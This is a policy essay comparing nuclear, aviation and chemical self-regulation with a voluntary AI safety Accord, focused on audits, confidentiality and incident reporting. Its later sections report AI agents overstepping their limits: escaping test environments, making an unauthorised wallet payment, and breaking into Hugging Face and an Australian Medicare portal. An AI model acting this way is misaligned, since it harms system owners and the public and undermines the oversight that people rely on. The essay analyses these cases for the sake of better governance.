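In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident called for strict federal standards, but it also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". That December, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

Utilities had a selfish reason to raise safety standards, because the Three Mile Island accident had hurt the reputation of every company that owned a reactor. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about them *Hostages of Each Other*. Utilities finished many reactors already under construction, but they started almost no new ones for the next three decades.

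The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2010 as a possible model for the oil industry. INPO inspected each plant every two years at that time, and an inspection took five to six weeks:

1. A team of about 20 people spent two weeks studying data from the plant. About a third of them worked for INPO permanently, and another third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months. The rest joined for that inspection only, and none of these could come from the utility that INPO was inspecting.
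2. The team spent two weeks at the plant. It examined operations, maintenance, engineering and training, and watched the operators handle simulated emergencies. Where possible, it also watched the reactor start up or shut down.
3. The team took a week to review its findings and write a report, and sometimes another week to go through it with INPO's president. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want plants to work by ticking boxes.
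4. The plant replied with a plan for fixing each problem. INPO paid closer attention to weak plants and could arrange for experts from other utilities to help them.

INPO also gave each plant a grade from 1 (best) to 5. At a conference most Novembers, its president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 utilities and told them every plant's grade. About 40% of plants received a 1, another 40–50% a 2, and 10–15% a 3 or 4. A chief executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5 triggered a shutdown, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At dinner, in front of everyone at the conference, INPO named and congratulated only the plants with a 1, which a former nuclear executive compared to receiving an Academy Award.

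Top grades also lowered what utilities paid for insurance from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company that covers plant owners against damage and interruptions to power production. The insurer also required owners to belong to INPO or show that they had equivalent oversight, though no owner had ever tried the second option.

In 2010, the insurer could read the grades at INPO's office but could not take copies. INPO now gives it copies of the evaluation reports themselves, according to the chapter that INPO wrote for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. (INPO otherwise keeps these reports confidential.)

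The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors and can shut them down. Its inspectors check whether plants obey federal rules, while INPO holds them to standards that often go further. In Camacho (2026), *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, calls INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". If INPO finds that a plant has broken a federal rule, it first tells the utility. If the utility doesn't report the problem, INPO makes sure the NRC finds out.

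The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) took most of a decade to gain real authority. From December 1984, its inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, including employees who slept on the job. INPO scheduled more inspections, met company officials and sent letters, but the plant did not improve enough. In 1987, partly because of INPO's concerns, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the company's recovery plan as seriously flawed, and several top executives lost their jobs.

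INPO pressed Philadelphia Electric for more than two years without success, and the company's leaders lost their jobs only after the regulator had closed their Peach Bottom plant. The other utilities concluded that INPO had a lot of power. But the case is rather poor evidence that peer pressure works alone, though it is good evidence that it works when a regulator backs it.

INPO now has 22 members, about 375 permanent and loaned staff, and a budget of around $110 million, mostly from members' dues. It matches industry salaries, which federal agencies often can't. It has relaxed its treatment of strong plants. Since 2021, they can get a visit from as few as four people between full peer reviews, while INPO monitors their operating data all year. If a member ignores a serious problem, INPO's chief executive can raise it with the member's chief executive and then with the member's board. As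 a last resort, INPO can suspend the member, which would put the member's insurance at risk.

### Whether the plants became safer

Serious nuclear accidents are too rare to show whether plants are improving, so researchers often count scrams instead. A scram is a rapid shutdown in which control rods enter the reactor to stop the nuclear reaction. Scrams at high power put great stress on equipment, and if something else fails at the same time, a minor fault can become an accident.

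*Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) covers 47 American plants that were running before 1976. It records the length of 5,349 periods of operation and whether each ended in a planned stop. The last two columns below are calculated from its averages.

| Period | Average run before a stop | Unplanned stops per year of running | Of these, stops that began with a scram |
|---|---|---|---|
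| 1976–79 | 26 days | 10.2 | 7.3 |
| 1980–85 | 33 days | 7.5 | 5.6 |
| 1986–91 | 53 days | 4.2 | 2.6 |

Unplanned stops fell by almost 60% and those that began with a scram by almost two thirds. But these raw rates can mislead, because the chance of an unplanned stop is high just after a restart, then falls, and rises again late in a long run. David and his colleagues therefore estimated the risk at each point in a run:

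risk after t days = λ(t) × exp(α + βx)

Here λ(t) is the usual risk after t days of running, x describes the run (such as how long ago the plant last refuelled) and β measures how much those details matter. The term α is specific to one plant in one period. If a plant's α falls by 0.69, its risk halves at every stage of the run.

With these adjustments, most of the improvement came after 1985, at least six years after the accident, and was concentrated in the plants that had been most prone to unplanned stops. Most plants with a low or moderate risk before 1980 did not improve significantly.

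That is roughly what one would expect from INPO, which concentrated on poor performers and gained much of its authority in the late 1980s. Some of the pattern could also be due to chance, since plants that had an unusually bad few years would tend to do better later. There are at least three other explanations for the improvement.

Regulation is the most obvious other explanation. In 1980 the NRC introduced a plan to redesign control rooms and increase training. It also inspected plants more often and, in the late 1980s, kept several closed for years. David and colleagues describe the safety effort after the accident as "NRC-led". The number of full-scale control-room simulators rose from 12 in 1979 to 71 in 1988, but the NRC and INPO were both pushing for better training, so it is hard to credit either alone.

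Operators also gained experience, and by the last period in the table all 47 plants had been running for at least ten years. The statistical model adjusts for a plant's first year of operation but not for what its staff learned later. Experience alone doesn't easily explain why most plants with good records didn't improve, though the worst plants may have had the most to learn.

The third explanation is ownership. From the late 1990s, price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent power companies. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared changes at these reactors with changes at reactors that had not been sold, and found that safety improved and generation increased after the sales. Hausman explains in a summary of the research, *Despite previous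 worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014), that managers in a competitive electricity market have an interest in avoiding safety incidents because a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down.

Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as problems with the data and methods in this research. They found a much smaller and less statistically significant effect from the sales. Even if Hausman's larger estimate is right, the sales can't explain the improvement of the 1980s, because they came later. The sales also aren't evidence for or against INPO, since both groups of reactors belonged to it. Still, competition did not obviously make the plants more dangerous.

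American nuclear plants became a lot safer after INPO was founded, and INPO probably helped, but no one can say how much of the improvement it caused. By the end of 1980 every American utility that was operating or building a reactor had joined, so there were no non-members to compare with the members.

INPO's inspections have also missed problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Both INPO and the NRC had overseen the plant for years. In 2003, INPO began special visits to look for this kind of corrosion. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants with too little scepticism, and has asked whether a body funded by the industry can be impartial.

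### Airlines set a target

In the late 1990s, US government agencies and the aviation industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. Its members included the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), airlines, aircraft makers and pilots' unions. They aimed to cut the risk of dying on an American commercial flight by 80% in ten years.

The team's experts studied past accidents, listed changes that might have prevented them, and estimated how much each would reduce the risk. Members then agreed to adopt the most promising changes and tracked the results. Several of these changes were meant to prevent crashes in which pilots flew a working aircraft into the ground. Airlines installed equipment that warns of approaching terrain, and the FAA made it compulsory. The FAA reported that the fatality risk fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, and attributed part of the drop to new aircraft and regulations.

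Flying had been getting safer long before the team was formed. According to the oil spill commission, major accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the mid-1950s to four or five in 1991, while the number of flights grew ten- to twentyfold. The risk per flight therefore fell by 97–98%, or about 9–11% a year. At that rate, it would have fallen by another 60–70% in ten years without the team. However, progress had slowed by the 1990s, which was a major reason for setting a target. The team probably deserves a good deal of credit, though not for the full 83%.

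The team issued no fines or grades. But the regulator was a member and could turn the team's recommendations into rules, and all the members agreed on what they were trying to reduce.

Working this closely with a regulator also carries a danger, because the regulator may come to rely too heavily on the companies it oversees. The oil spill commission praised the FAA for letting engineers employed by manufacturers such as Boeing approve technical data on its behalf. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, congressional investigators concluded that the FAA had delegated too much to the company. The team's record did not include either crash because both airlines were foreign.

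### A chemical programme without penalties

The chemical industry's equivalent of Three Mile Island came in 1984, when gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies launched a programme called Responsible Care the following year, and the main American trade association later made it a condition of membership. Companies promised to follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution, handling chemicals safely and talking to their neighbours. In the early years, the association let companies assess their own progress, did not require outside inspections and did not punish those that fell short.

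King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had worked. They used the toxic emissions that American plants had to report to the government, weighted by how harmful each chemical was, and compared plants of similar size in the same line of business. From the late 1980s to the mid-1990s, members improved more slowly than non-members.

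This is strong evidence that a public promise and some encouragement from other executives aren't enough to raise standards. It doesn't prove that joining made companies worse, because firms with a pollution problem had more reason to want the programme's good name and may have been slower to improve for other reasons. King and Lenox thought that without penalties, poor performers could join and benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the required work.

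The oil spill commission judged the programme more favourably, citing research that attributed its success to executives of leading firms, who pressed laggards at industry meetings to follow the codes. Such pressure was probably real, but accounts of it show only that executives talked to each other, whereas King and Lenox measured the plants' emissions.

The choice of measure may explain some of the disagreement. A disaster like Bhopal hurts every chemical company, but ordinary emissions from one plant mostly hurt the people who live near it. Companies therefore had much more reason to police each other's accident risks than each other's routine pollution. A later study of Responsible Care by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) found fewer accidents at members' plants. A safety body may do well on the risks that threaten all its members and badly on the others.

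### Testing the Accord against the record

Five conditions might explain why INPO and the aviation team seem to have done better than Responsible Care:

| Condition | INPO | Aviation team | Responsible Care, early years | The Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All firms suffer from one firm's accident | Yes | Yes | For disasters, but not for ordinary pollution | Partly |
| Few members | Yes | Yes | No, more than 100 companies | Yes |
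| Expert inspectors | Yes, many from other plants | Yes, through the FAA | No | Not yet clear |
| Financial penalty | Yes, through insurance | No | No | No |
| A regulator in reserve | Yes | Yes, as a member | Weak, as most of the emissions were legal | No |

Three cases are too few to show which condition matters most. The aviation team managed without a financial penalty, so a penalty may not be essential. Both of the more successful bodies had a strong regulator, which the Accord so far lacks.

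INPO's founders assumed that each company had a stake in how the others behaved. The Accord makes each company responsible only for its own technology, and each company's checkers report to its own board. If Meta's controls are weak, nothing in the four layers lets Google find out or object. The signatories have some common interest, because a serious accident at one company could lead to harsh laws for all of them. But an AI company can also gain customers when a rival's product fails, which electric utilities rarely could in 1979 because most had a regional monopoly.

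The Accord is small enough that its six chief executives can easily meet together, and each would notice if another stopped making an effort. But several important AI developers are outside it, whereas INPO included every company that operated a reactor.

INPO itself is now struggling to recruit newcomers. Camacho reports that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactor designs has joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to another, Aalo Atomics, said it was "too early" to commit fully, partly because the NRC has not decided how it will oversee very small reactors. Others are considering joining, and most have not built anything yet. But a start-up that has never had a reactor shut down unexpectedly is more likely to see INPO as red tape, and an accident at its plant would hurt the established companies too.

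The internal checking team will probably know the company's models best, but its members depend on the company for their careers. The US Navy dealt with a similar problem after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. It separated the managers responsible for cost and schedule from the engineers who decide which designs are acceptable. Managers can choose only from the approved designs, and a third office enforces the safety rules. The Navy had been losing a submarine about every three years to causes other than combat, but it has not lost one certified under the new system. An AI company could similarly give its checking team the power to stop a release, though the Accord does not explicitly require this.

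The external auditor should be more independent but may know less. INPO solves this by borrowing engineers from other plants, who know the work and don't answer to the managers they are inspecting. For AI, this would mean OpenAI's engineers examining Anthropic's controls, which neither company is likely to welcome. The published text also doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this kind of gap a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the auditors. The question is reasonable, although her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit if companies needed an accredited auditor.

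The Accord imposes no financial penalty on a signatory that gets a bad audit. INPO's members share an insurer that sees their evaluations, but AI companies have no equivalent. They could create one, but it would have little history from which to estimate the likelihood of a loss and set premiums. The board committee may be the most promising substitute, because directors can cut executives' pay. A company could already decide that its leaders will lose part of their bonuses if the auditor finds a serious problem they have left unfixed, though the Accord has no such provision.

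No federal agency can shut down a dangerous AI model the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut down a reactor. Trump assigned a group led by the National Security Agency to develop the voluntary framework for reviewing models before release, according to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026). Early access could help officials spot a danger, but they would then have to persuade the company to act. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the Accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight behind it. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House is considering turning the framework into binding regulation. If the companies believe this could happen, they may already have some reason to perform well.

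Voluntary programmes have failed badly when regulators relied on them too much. In 2004, the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The agency's chairman ended the programme in 2008, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed". The oil spill commission also cites the Environmental Protection Agency, which held back from regulating toxic coal ash while electric utilities followed a voluntary plan. In 2008, a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash and water.

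Even a successful industry body can weaken the regulator it depends on. The NRC plans to inspect plants less often, and Nieh has justified this partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture. The plants may well be safe enough for fewer inspections, but if INPO works as well as it does because the NRC is watching, cutting inspections could weaken both organizations. The Accord could have a similar effect before a regulator even exists, by persuading Congress that AI companies don't need one.

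An industry body can also go wrong if it both sets safety standards and lobbies for its industry. The American Petroleum Institute wrote drilling standards and also lobbied for oil companies. For years, it resisted a federal rule that would have required every company to have a full safety management system. INPO does not lobby for nuclear power, partly to protect its credibility. The Accord has no separate organisation that could be kept independent of the signatories' lobbyists.

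### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Nuclear operators agree on counting scrams, or emergency reactor shutdowns, as a measure of safety. A scram means roughly the same thing at every plant and is hard to hide, and fewer scrams usually mean a lower risk of an accident. AI companies have no comparable agreed measure of how safe a model is.

Counting incidents would not solve the problem, because a ranking based on the count would reward companies for looking less carefully. Suppose one company runs 1,000 test sessions and catches its model trying to escape from the test environment five times, while another runs 100,000 sessions and catches 50 attempts. The second company has ten times as many incidents but a rate of 0.05%, compared with 0.5% for the first. If the second company also used harder tests, even the rates would not be comparable.

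AI also changes much faster than nuclear technology. INPO could inspect a plant every two years because the reactor would be almost the same at the next visit. ExxonMobil's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, told the oil spill commission that INPO's principles could help his industry, but that drilling kept moving to new places and using new technologies. The problem is worse for AI because a company may release several models between inspections, so an auditor's verdict on one model would soon be out of date. A verdict on the organisation, such as whether managers listen to engineers who report problems, would last longer, so INPO's approach to safety culture may transfer better than its approach to equipment.

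AI companies also have more secrets to protect from each other than utilities do. One plant's electricity is the same as another's, so a utility loses few customers by showing a visitor how it maintains a pump. Michael Bromwich, then the chief federal regulator of offshore drilling, warned that oil companies might resist inspections that revealed confidential technology to competitors. INPO has kept its members even where they now compete to sell power, which is encouraging. But the way an AI company monitors its model may reveal a lot about how it built the model.

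Finally, safer plants made more money. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple scram costs about $10 million, so preventing 11 scrams across the industry would save enough to cover INPO's annual budget. Some AI safety work is profitable for the same reason, because customers don't want a model that breaks into other people's computers. But a company that delays a model to investigate a rare danger loses sales immediately, and it may never learn whether the delay prevented any harm.

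The easiest part of INPO to copy is probably the private meeting where chief executives hear each other's grades. The White House task force already brings the signatories together, and embarrassing poor performers in front of their peers takes few resources. But the grades have to mean the same thing for every company. With six sets of internal standards and up to six different auditors, the same safety practices might earn a 2 at Google and a 4 at Nvidia.

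## Who gets to see the safety information

INPO tells utility executives every nuclear plant's grade, but the people who live near a plant never learn whether it got a 1 or a 4. How transparent INPO is therefore depends on the audience.

Transparency, in this sense, means that a particular audience can get information about safety and use it. A consortium has four main audiences:

- Other members can look for the same fault in their own systems.
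- The government can order changes, punish a company or write better rules.
- Customers can pick a safer product or take precautions.
- The public, including researchers and journalists, can check whether anyone else is acting on the information.

Developers, customers and voters need different safety information. If a model breaks out of a test environment, a rival developer needs the technical details. A hospital that uses the model needs to know whether the same thing could happen on its own network. Voters mostly need to know how often such incidents happen and whether someone fixed the cause.

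A consortium can get its members to share more safety information with each other by keeping it from everyone else. Suppose a company will explain a model's escape to five rivals only if they promise to tell nobody else. The rivals gain and the public loses nothing if the company would otherwise have kept quiet, but the public loses a report if the company would otherwise have published one. The effect of a confidentiality agreement therefore depends on what members would have done without it, which outsiders can rarely find out.

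### Whether confidentiality buys candour

Industry bodies usually defend confidentiality on the ground that people speak more frankly in private. The argument needs four premises:

1. People inside a company know about mistakes and near misses that outsiders would struggle to discover.
2. They report fewer of them, or leave out the embarrassing parts, if a report could lead to punishment, a lawsuit or lost sales.
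3. A confidential channel removes enough of this fear to produce more or better reports.
4. The few people who see those reports improve safety by more than a wider audience could have done with fewer or vaguer ones.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) applies this argument to AI, warning that the value of sharing "erodes quickly" if participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability.

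Premise 1 is the safest assumption, although it weakens when a regulator can demand the information or when the accident happens on somebody else's computer. Premise 2 is plausible for an employee who could lose her job, but less obvious for a company, which may publish its failures to look honest or because it expects them to leak.

Premise 3 combines two separate remedies, protection from punishment and secrecy. An employee who fears punishment needs a promise that nobody will punish her, and a regulator can make that promise and still publish what she reported.

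Premise 4 is the weakest. INPO knew about Peach Bottom's problems for more than two years before the plant shut down, and the plant's neighbours might have pressed for action sooner if they had known too. Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether a safety body is doing its job.

The effect of confidentiality on safety also depends on how many companies are outside the consortium. Suppose ten companies build similar models and five of them are members. If reports are published in full, members' staff report 30 faults and all ten companies can fix them, which makes 300 possible fixes. If only members see the reports, staff report 50 faults but only five companies can fix them, which makes 250. Confidentiality therefore reduces safety in this example, even though staff report more faults. Because half of the companies are outside the consortium, it would improve safety only if staff reported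 more than 60 faults, twice as many as they would in public.

Another argument for secrecy, separate from candour, is that publishing a working method for getting past a model's safeguards helps attackers until developers have fixed the weakness. That justifies delaying publication, but it is a poor reason to keep an old incident secret forever.

### The nuclear reports in court

American judges spent eight years considering whether INPO's secrecy was legal, and for much of that time they asked for evidence of premise 2.

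INPO collects and analyses reports of significant events at nuclear plants, using what the D.C. Circuit's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1992) calls "candid comments and evaluations" from plant employees. It gave the reports to its members, to some other companies in the industry and to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, on the understanding that nobody would pass them on without its consent. In 1984, the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group that Ralph Nader founded, asked the commission for copies under the Freedom of Information Act. The commission refused, citing an exemption for confidential commercial information.

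Under a 1974 precedent, such information counted as confidential if releasing it would probably either make it harder for the government to get necessary information in future or substantially harm the provider's competitive position. The first condition is roughly the candour argument in legal form.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992) follows the case through the courts. A trial judge ruled for the commission in 1986, but the appeals court wanted evidence of exactly how publication would reduce the quality of the reports. The trial court ruled for the commission again in 1990, this time because the reports helped it regulate more efficiently. A second appeals panel still found the evidence insufficient.

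The full appeals court then reheard the case and, in August 1992, changed the test by seven votes to four. It held that information a company gives the government voluntarily is confidential if the company would not customarily release it to the public. The 1974 test would apply only to information that companies must provide. INPO did not customarily release its reports, so the commission could withhold them. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on the appeals court, wrote the dissent.

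The ruling therefore gives weak support to the candour argument. Two panels had asked for proof that publicity would make the reports less candid and were not satisfied with what they received, but the new test no longer required that proof. The majority was concerned that INPO could stop sending its reports, though the commission had general authority to compel such information. The main risk was that the reports would become less candid, and nobody had measured that risk.

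The 1992 test also gave companies a reason to prefer voluntary reporting, because it protected voluntary reports more strongly than compulsory ones. The Supreme Court narrowed this difference in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) by dropping the requirement to show competitive harm. AI companies still want more certainty. In testimony to Congress in June 2026, Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, asked for clear guidance on when sensitive information that companies volunteer to agencies may become public (Meserole 2026).

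### How pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction and flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. A United Airlines crew had misunderstood a similar instruction a few weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning TWA's.

The FAA set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. It works like this:

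1. A pilot, air traffic controller or other aviation worker sends NASA a report of something unsafe. The form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details.
2. Analysts read the report and call the reporter if they need more detail. If the hazard is urgent, they alert the FAA or others who can fix it.
3. NASA returns the strip to the reporter as proof of filing and removes names and other identifying details from the report.
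4. Many of the reports then go into a public database that anyone can search.

The FAA can still record a violation it learns of from another source, but it waives the fine or suspension if the reporter filed within ten days, broke the rule unintentionally and has had no violation in the previous five years. Reports of accidents and crimes get no protection, and NASA passes them on with the names attached.

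NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, which suggests that publishing reports does not deter people from filing them if their identities are removed. This is better evidence than the nuclear case provides, although many people file because they want the waiver. The reports also can't show how common a hazard is, because filing is voluntary. Passengers can't use the database to choose an airline, because NASA removes company names too.

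Aviation deals with the fear of punishment and the fear of exposure separately. In the nuclear industry, INPO's secrecy protects both utilities and the workers who talk to it, so the public doesn't learn what mistakes were made or who made them.

An AI version of aviation's incident reporting system would let an engineer at any developer tell a neutral body about a failure without risking her job. Keeping reports anonymous would be much harder than in aviation, because thousands of crews fly similar aircraft but only a few companies train frontier models. A report that a model broke into a well-known website would identify the developer even if it named no one. Waiving penalties for companies would also need care, because a model's break-in may be an act that aviation's rules would exclude as a crime if a person had done it deliberately.

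### What AI companies tell each other

The Frontier Model Forum's members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about dangers specific to frontier AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* restricts sharing to member firms and to three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and ways to corrupt training data.
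- Threats, meaning attempts to steal or manipulate a model, and who might be behind them.
- Capabilities of concern, such as the ability to help build biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously.

The six members may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing models, improving safeguards or creating training data that fixes a known safety gap. This should make it less risky to describe a dangerous capability to a rival. But outsiders can't tell how the Forum enforces this limit because the full agreement is not public, as noted in the online comment *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*.

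In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It also described guidance that members had developed from this material on prompts that could serve either research or an attack. By May, the Forum credited the information-sharing agreement with "concrete safety and security improvements" across its members. It has not published a count of these improvements or an example of one company changing a particular control after hearing from another. Secrecy may be unavoidable for new vulnerabilities, but old ones would be safe to describe.

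The agreement also leaves out Nvidia and xAI, which signed the Accord, and includes Microsoft and Amazon, which did not. The Forum plans to try sharing information with other frontier developers and to build channels to governments.

The Forum distinguishes sharing information with peers from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority after a specified kind of event, and from incident response, which means containing the damage. It recommends that sharing not by itself trigger a duty to report to a regulator, because companies would share less if it did. That makes sense for near misses, but if a model has already harmed somebody, a company could tell its competitors in confidence without telling the victim.

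### How much the public could check after 2023

The promises companies made at the White House in 2023 covered more audiences. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They searched for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that the 15 original companies and Apple, which joined in July 2024, had kept their promises. Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed on 76% of the answers. The whole team settled the rest.

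The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83% and Apple worst with 13%. Among the Accord's other signatories, Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77%, Meta 67% and Nvidia 50%. xAI had not made the commitments.

Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, with an average of 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. They averaged 34% on encouraging outsiders to report vulnerabilities. The results on information sharing show how easily a company can join something without telling anyone much:

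| What the researchers looked for | Companies with public evidence |
|---|---|
| Belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 of 16 |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 of 16 |
| Shares non-public information with the government | 2 of 16 |

Every company met the first criterion by belonging to a consortium that the government's AI Safety Institute had organised, but only OpenAI and Anthropic met the last, because they had agreed to let the institute test their models.

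A low score doesn't show that a company broke its promise, since the researchers counted only what it had disclosed and only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly. Companies also have a good reason not to describe their defences against theft in detail. But at least one company had public evidence for each question about weight security, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

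The Forum's six members averaged 74% and the other ten companies 41%. This gap does not by itself show that an industry body improves disclosure, because the members are mostly large frontier developers, for whom the White House designed the commitments. Forum membership also earned companies a point on one of the 30 questions, worth about three percentage points.

Wang and colleagues blame part of the result on the commitments, which included no way to monitor what companies did. They suggest that companies publish what they have done six months after making a commitment. For the Accord, that would be the end of March 2027.

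### What the government sees, and who reads the audits

The June 2026 executive order lets the government examine new models much more closely but gives everyone else very little information. Officials promise confidentiality to companies that submit a model for review. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that the capability threshold is classified, so a small developer may not know whether its model is above it. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that if the framework stayed unpublished, companies that officials had not briefed could face a complicated choice about whether to opt in.

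A company may be more willing to hand over an unreleased model if it knows the results won't appear in the press. But the government could publish which models it has tested, and whether developers fixed the problems testers found, without revealing how to exploit a weakness. At present, a hospital can't find out from the government whether a model it wants to buy went through the review.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the AI Safety Institute, publishes some evaluations. All those listed in the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* are of Chinese models. These may be easier to publish because CAISI can test publicly downloadable models without promising their developers anything. The public record doesn't yet show how agencies use the results.

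The Accord specifies even less about who gets to see safety information. Each company must show its audit reports to its own board committee, but it doesn't have to show them to anyone else. The December timetable that Stan sets out did not add the task force, the other signatories or the public as required recipients. If a company volunteered a report to the task force, the principle behind the 1992 ruling would probably let officials keep it secret.

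Developers can serve several audiences by writing more than one version of a safety report. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, considers OpenAI's proposal that developers publish safety reports with "appropriate redactions". She objects that the developer would both write the report and decide what to remove, and that the yearly audit would not check whether the report was complete. She proposes filing the full version confidentially with a regulator and letting someone else settle disputes about the redactions.

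The same could work for the Accord's audits. Customers might get a third version, since cloud-computing companies already show business customers an outside auditor's security report under a confidentiality agreement. Choosing who receives the full version is awkward because the head of the FTC helps lead the task force, and a company might hesitate to give a law enforcer a list of its failures. Aviation had this problem in 1975 and solved it by sending the reports to NASA instead.

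### Ninety-two days in Australia

OpenAI has published more about its failures than any agreement required. It launched a disclosure framework in September 2026 that covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. By mid-October it had described 19 cases. In one, a model made a payment from someone else's cryptocurrency wallet. In another, a model bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data.

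OpenAI published these accounts without any promise of immunity, which counts against the strongest form of premise 2. But OpenAI chose what to publish, and it did not name the website with the hospital data. It also began publishing after an embarrassing incident in July, when its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that most of the 19 cases happened in May or June and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later.

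The best-documented delay involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. In June, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, the agent broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia. It retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

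Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the later steps from documents tabled in the Australian parliament:

| Stage | Dates (Australian time) | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| From that record to an email to Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

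OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, though the company may have noticed it slightly earlier. The team found it while searching billions of old training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face incident.

More than half of the delay therefore came before anyone at OpenAI knew about the break-in, and no promise of confidentiality could have shortened that part. Better monitoring, which the Accord's first layer promises, could have shortened it. OpenAI says it now monitors all its evaluation and reinforcement-learning traffic (reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results). The Forum's agreement might have helped if another company had described a similar break-in early enough for OpenAI to search its own logs sooner.

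The next 29 days are harder to excuse. OpenAI intended to send a detailed account after its investigation, and it now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI’s Australia incident*, argues that the failure to tell Australia matters more than the hack. That seems right in this case, because the data was not especially sensitive, but the portal's security flaw remained open to anyone else who found it.

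In May, a month before the breach, the Forum warned that short deadlines can produce premature and unreliable reports. Requiring less information at first would address this. European data-protection law gives companies 72 hours to notify the regulator of a serious data breach and lets them supply the details later. A similar rule requiring AI developers to notify both the regulator and the system's owner would have cut this stage from 29 days to three.

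Australia was mostly responsible for the last nine days of delay. OpenAI wrote to a public inbox for security tips, which staff checked once a day, and the agency then took until 15 September to confirm the flaw. A named contact on each side would have helped. So would discussing the breach when Australia's acting prime minister met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier that month. The acting prime minister later said that Altman had not mentioned it.

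If detection had taken one day, the first notice had followed within three, and a known contact had passed it on within another day, the delay would have been five days instead of 92. None of the existing arrangements combines all three. The federal review examines models shortly before release, but this was an internal agent. An aviation-style database would have warned other developers but removed the details that Services Australia needed. The Accord's auditors might have noticed the delay, but only afterwards, and they would have told OpenAI's board.

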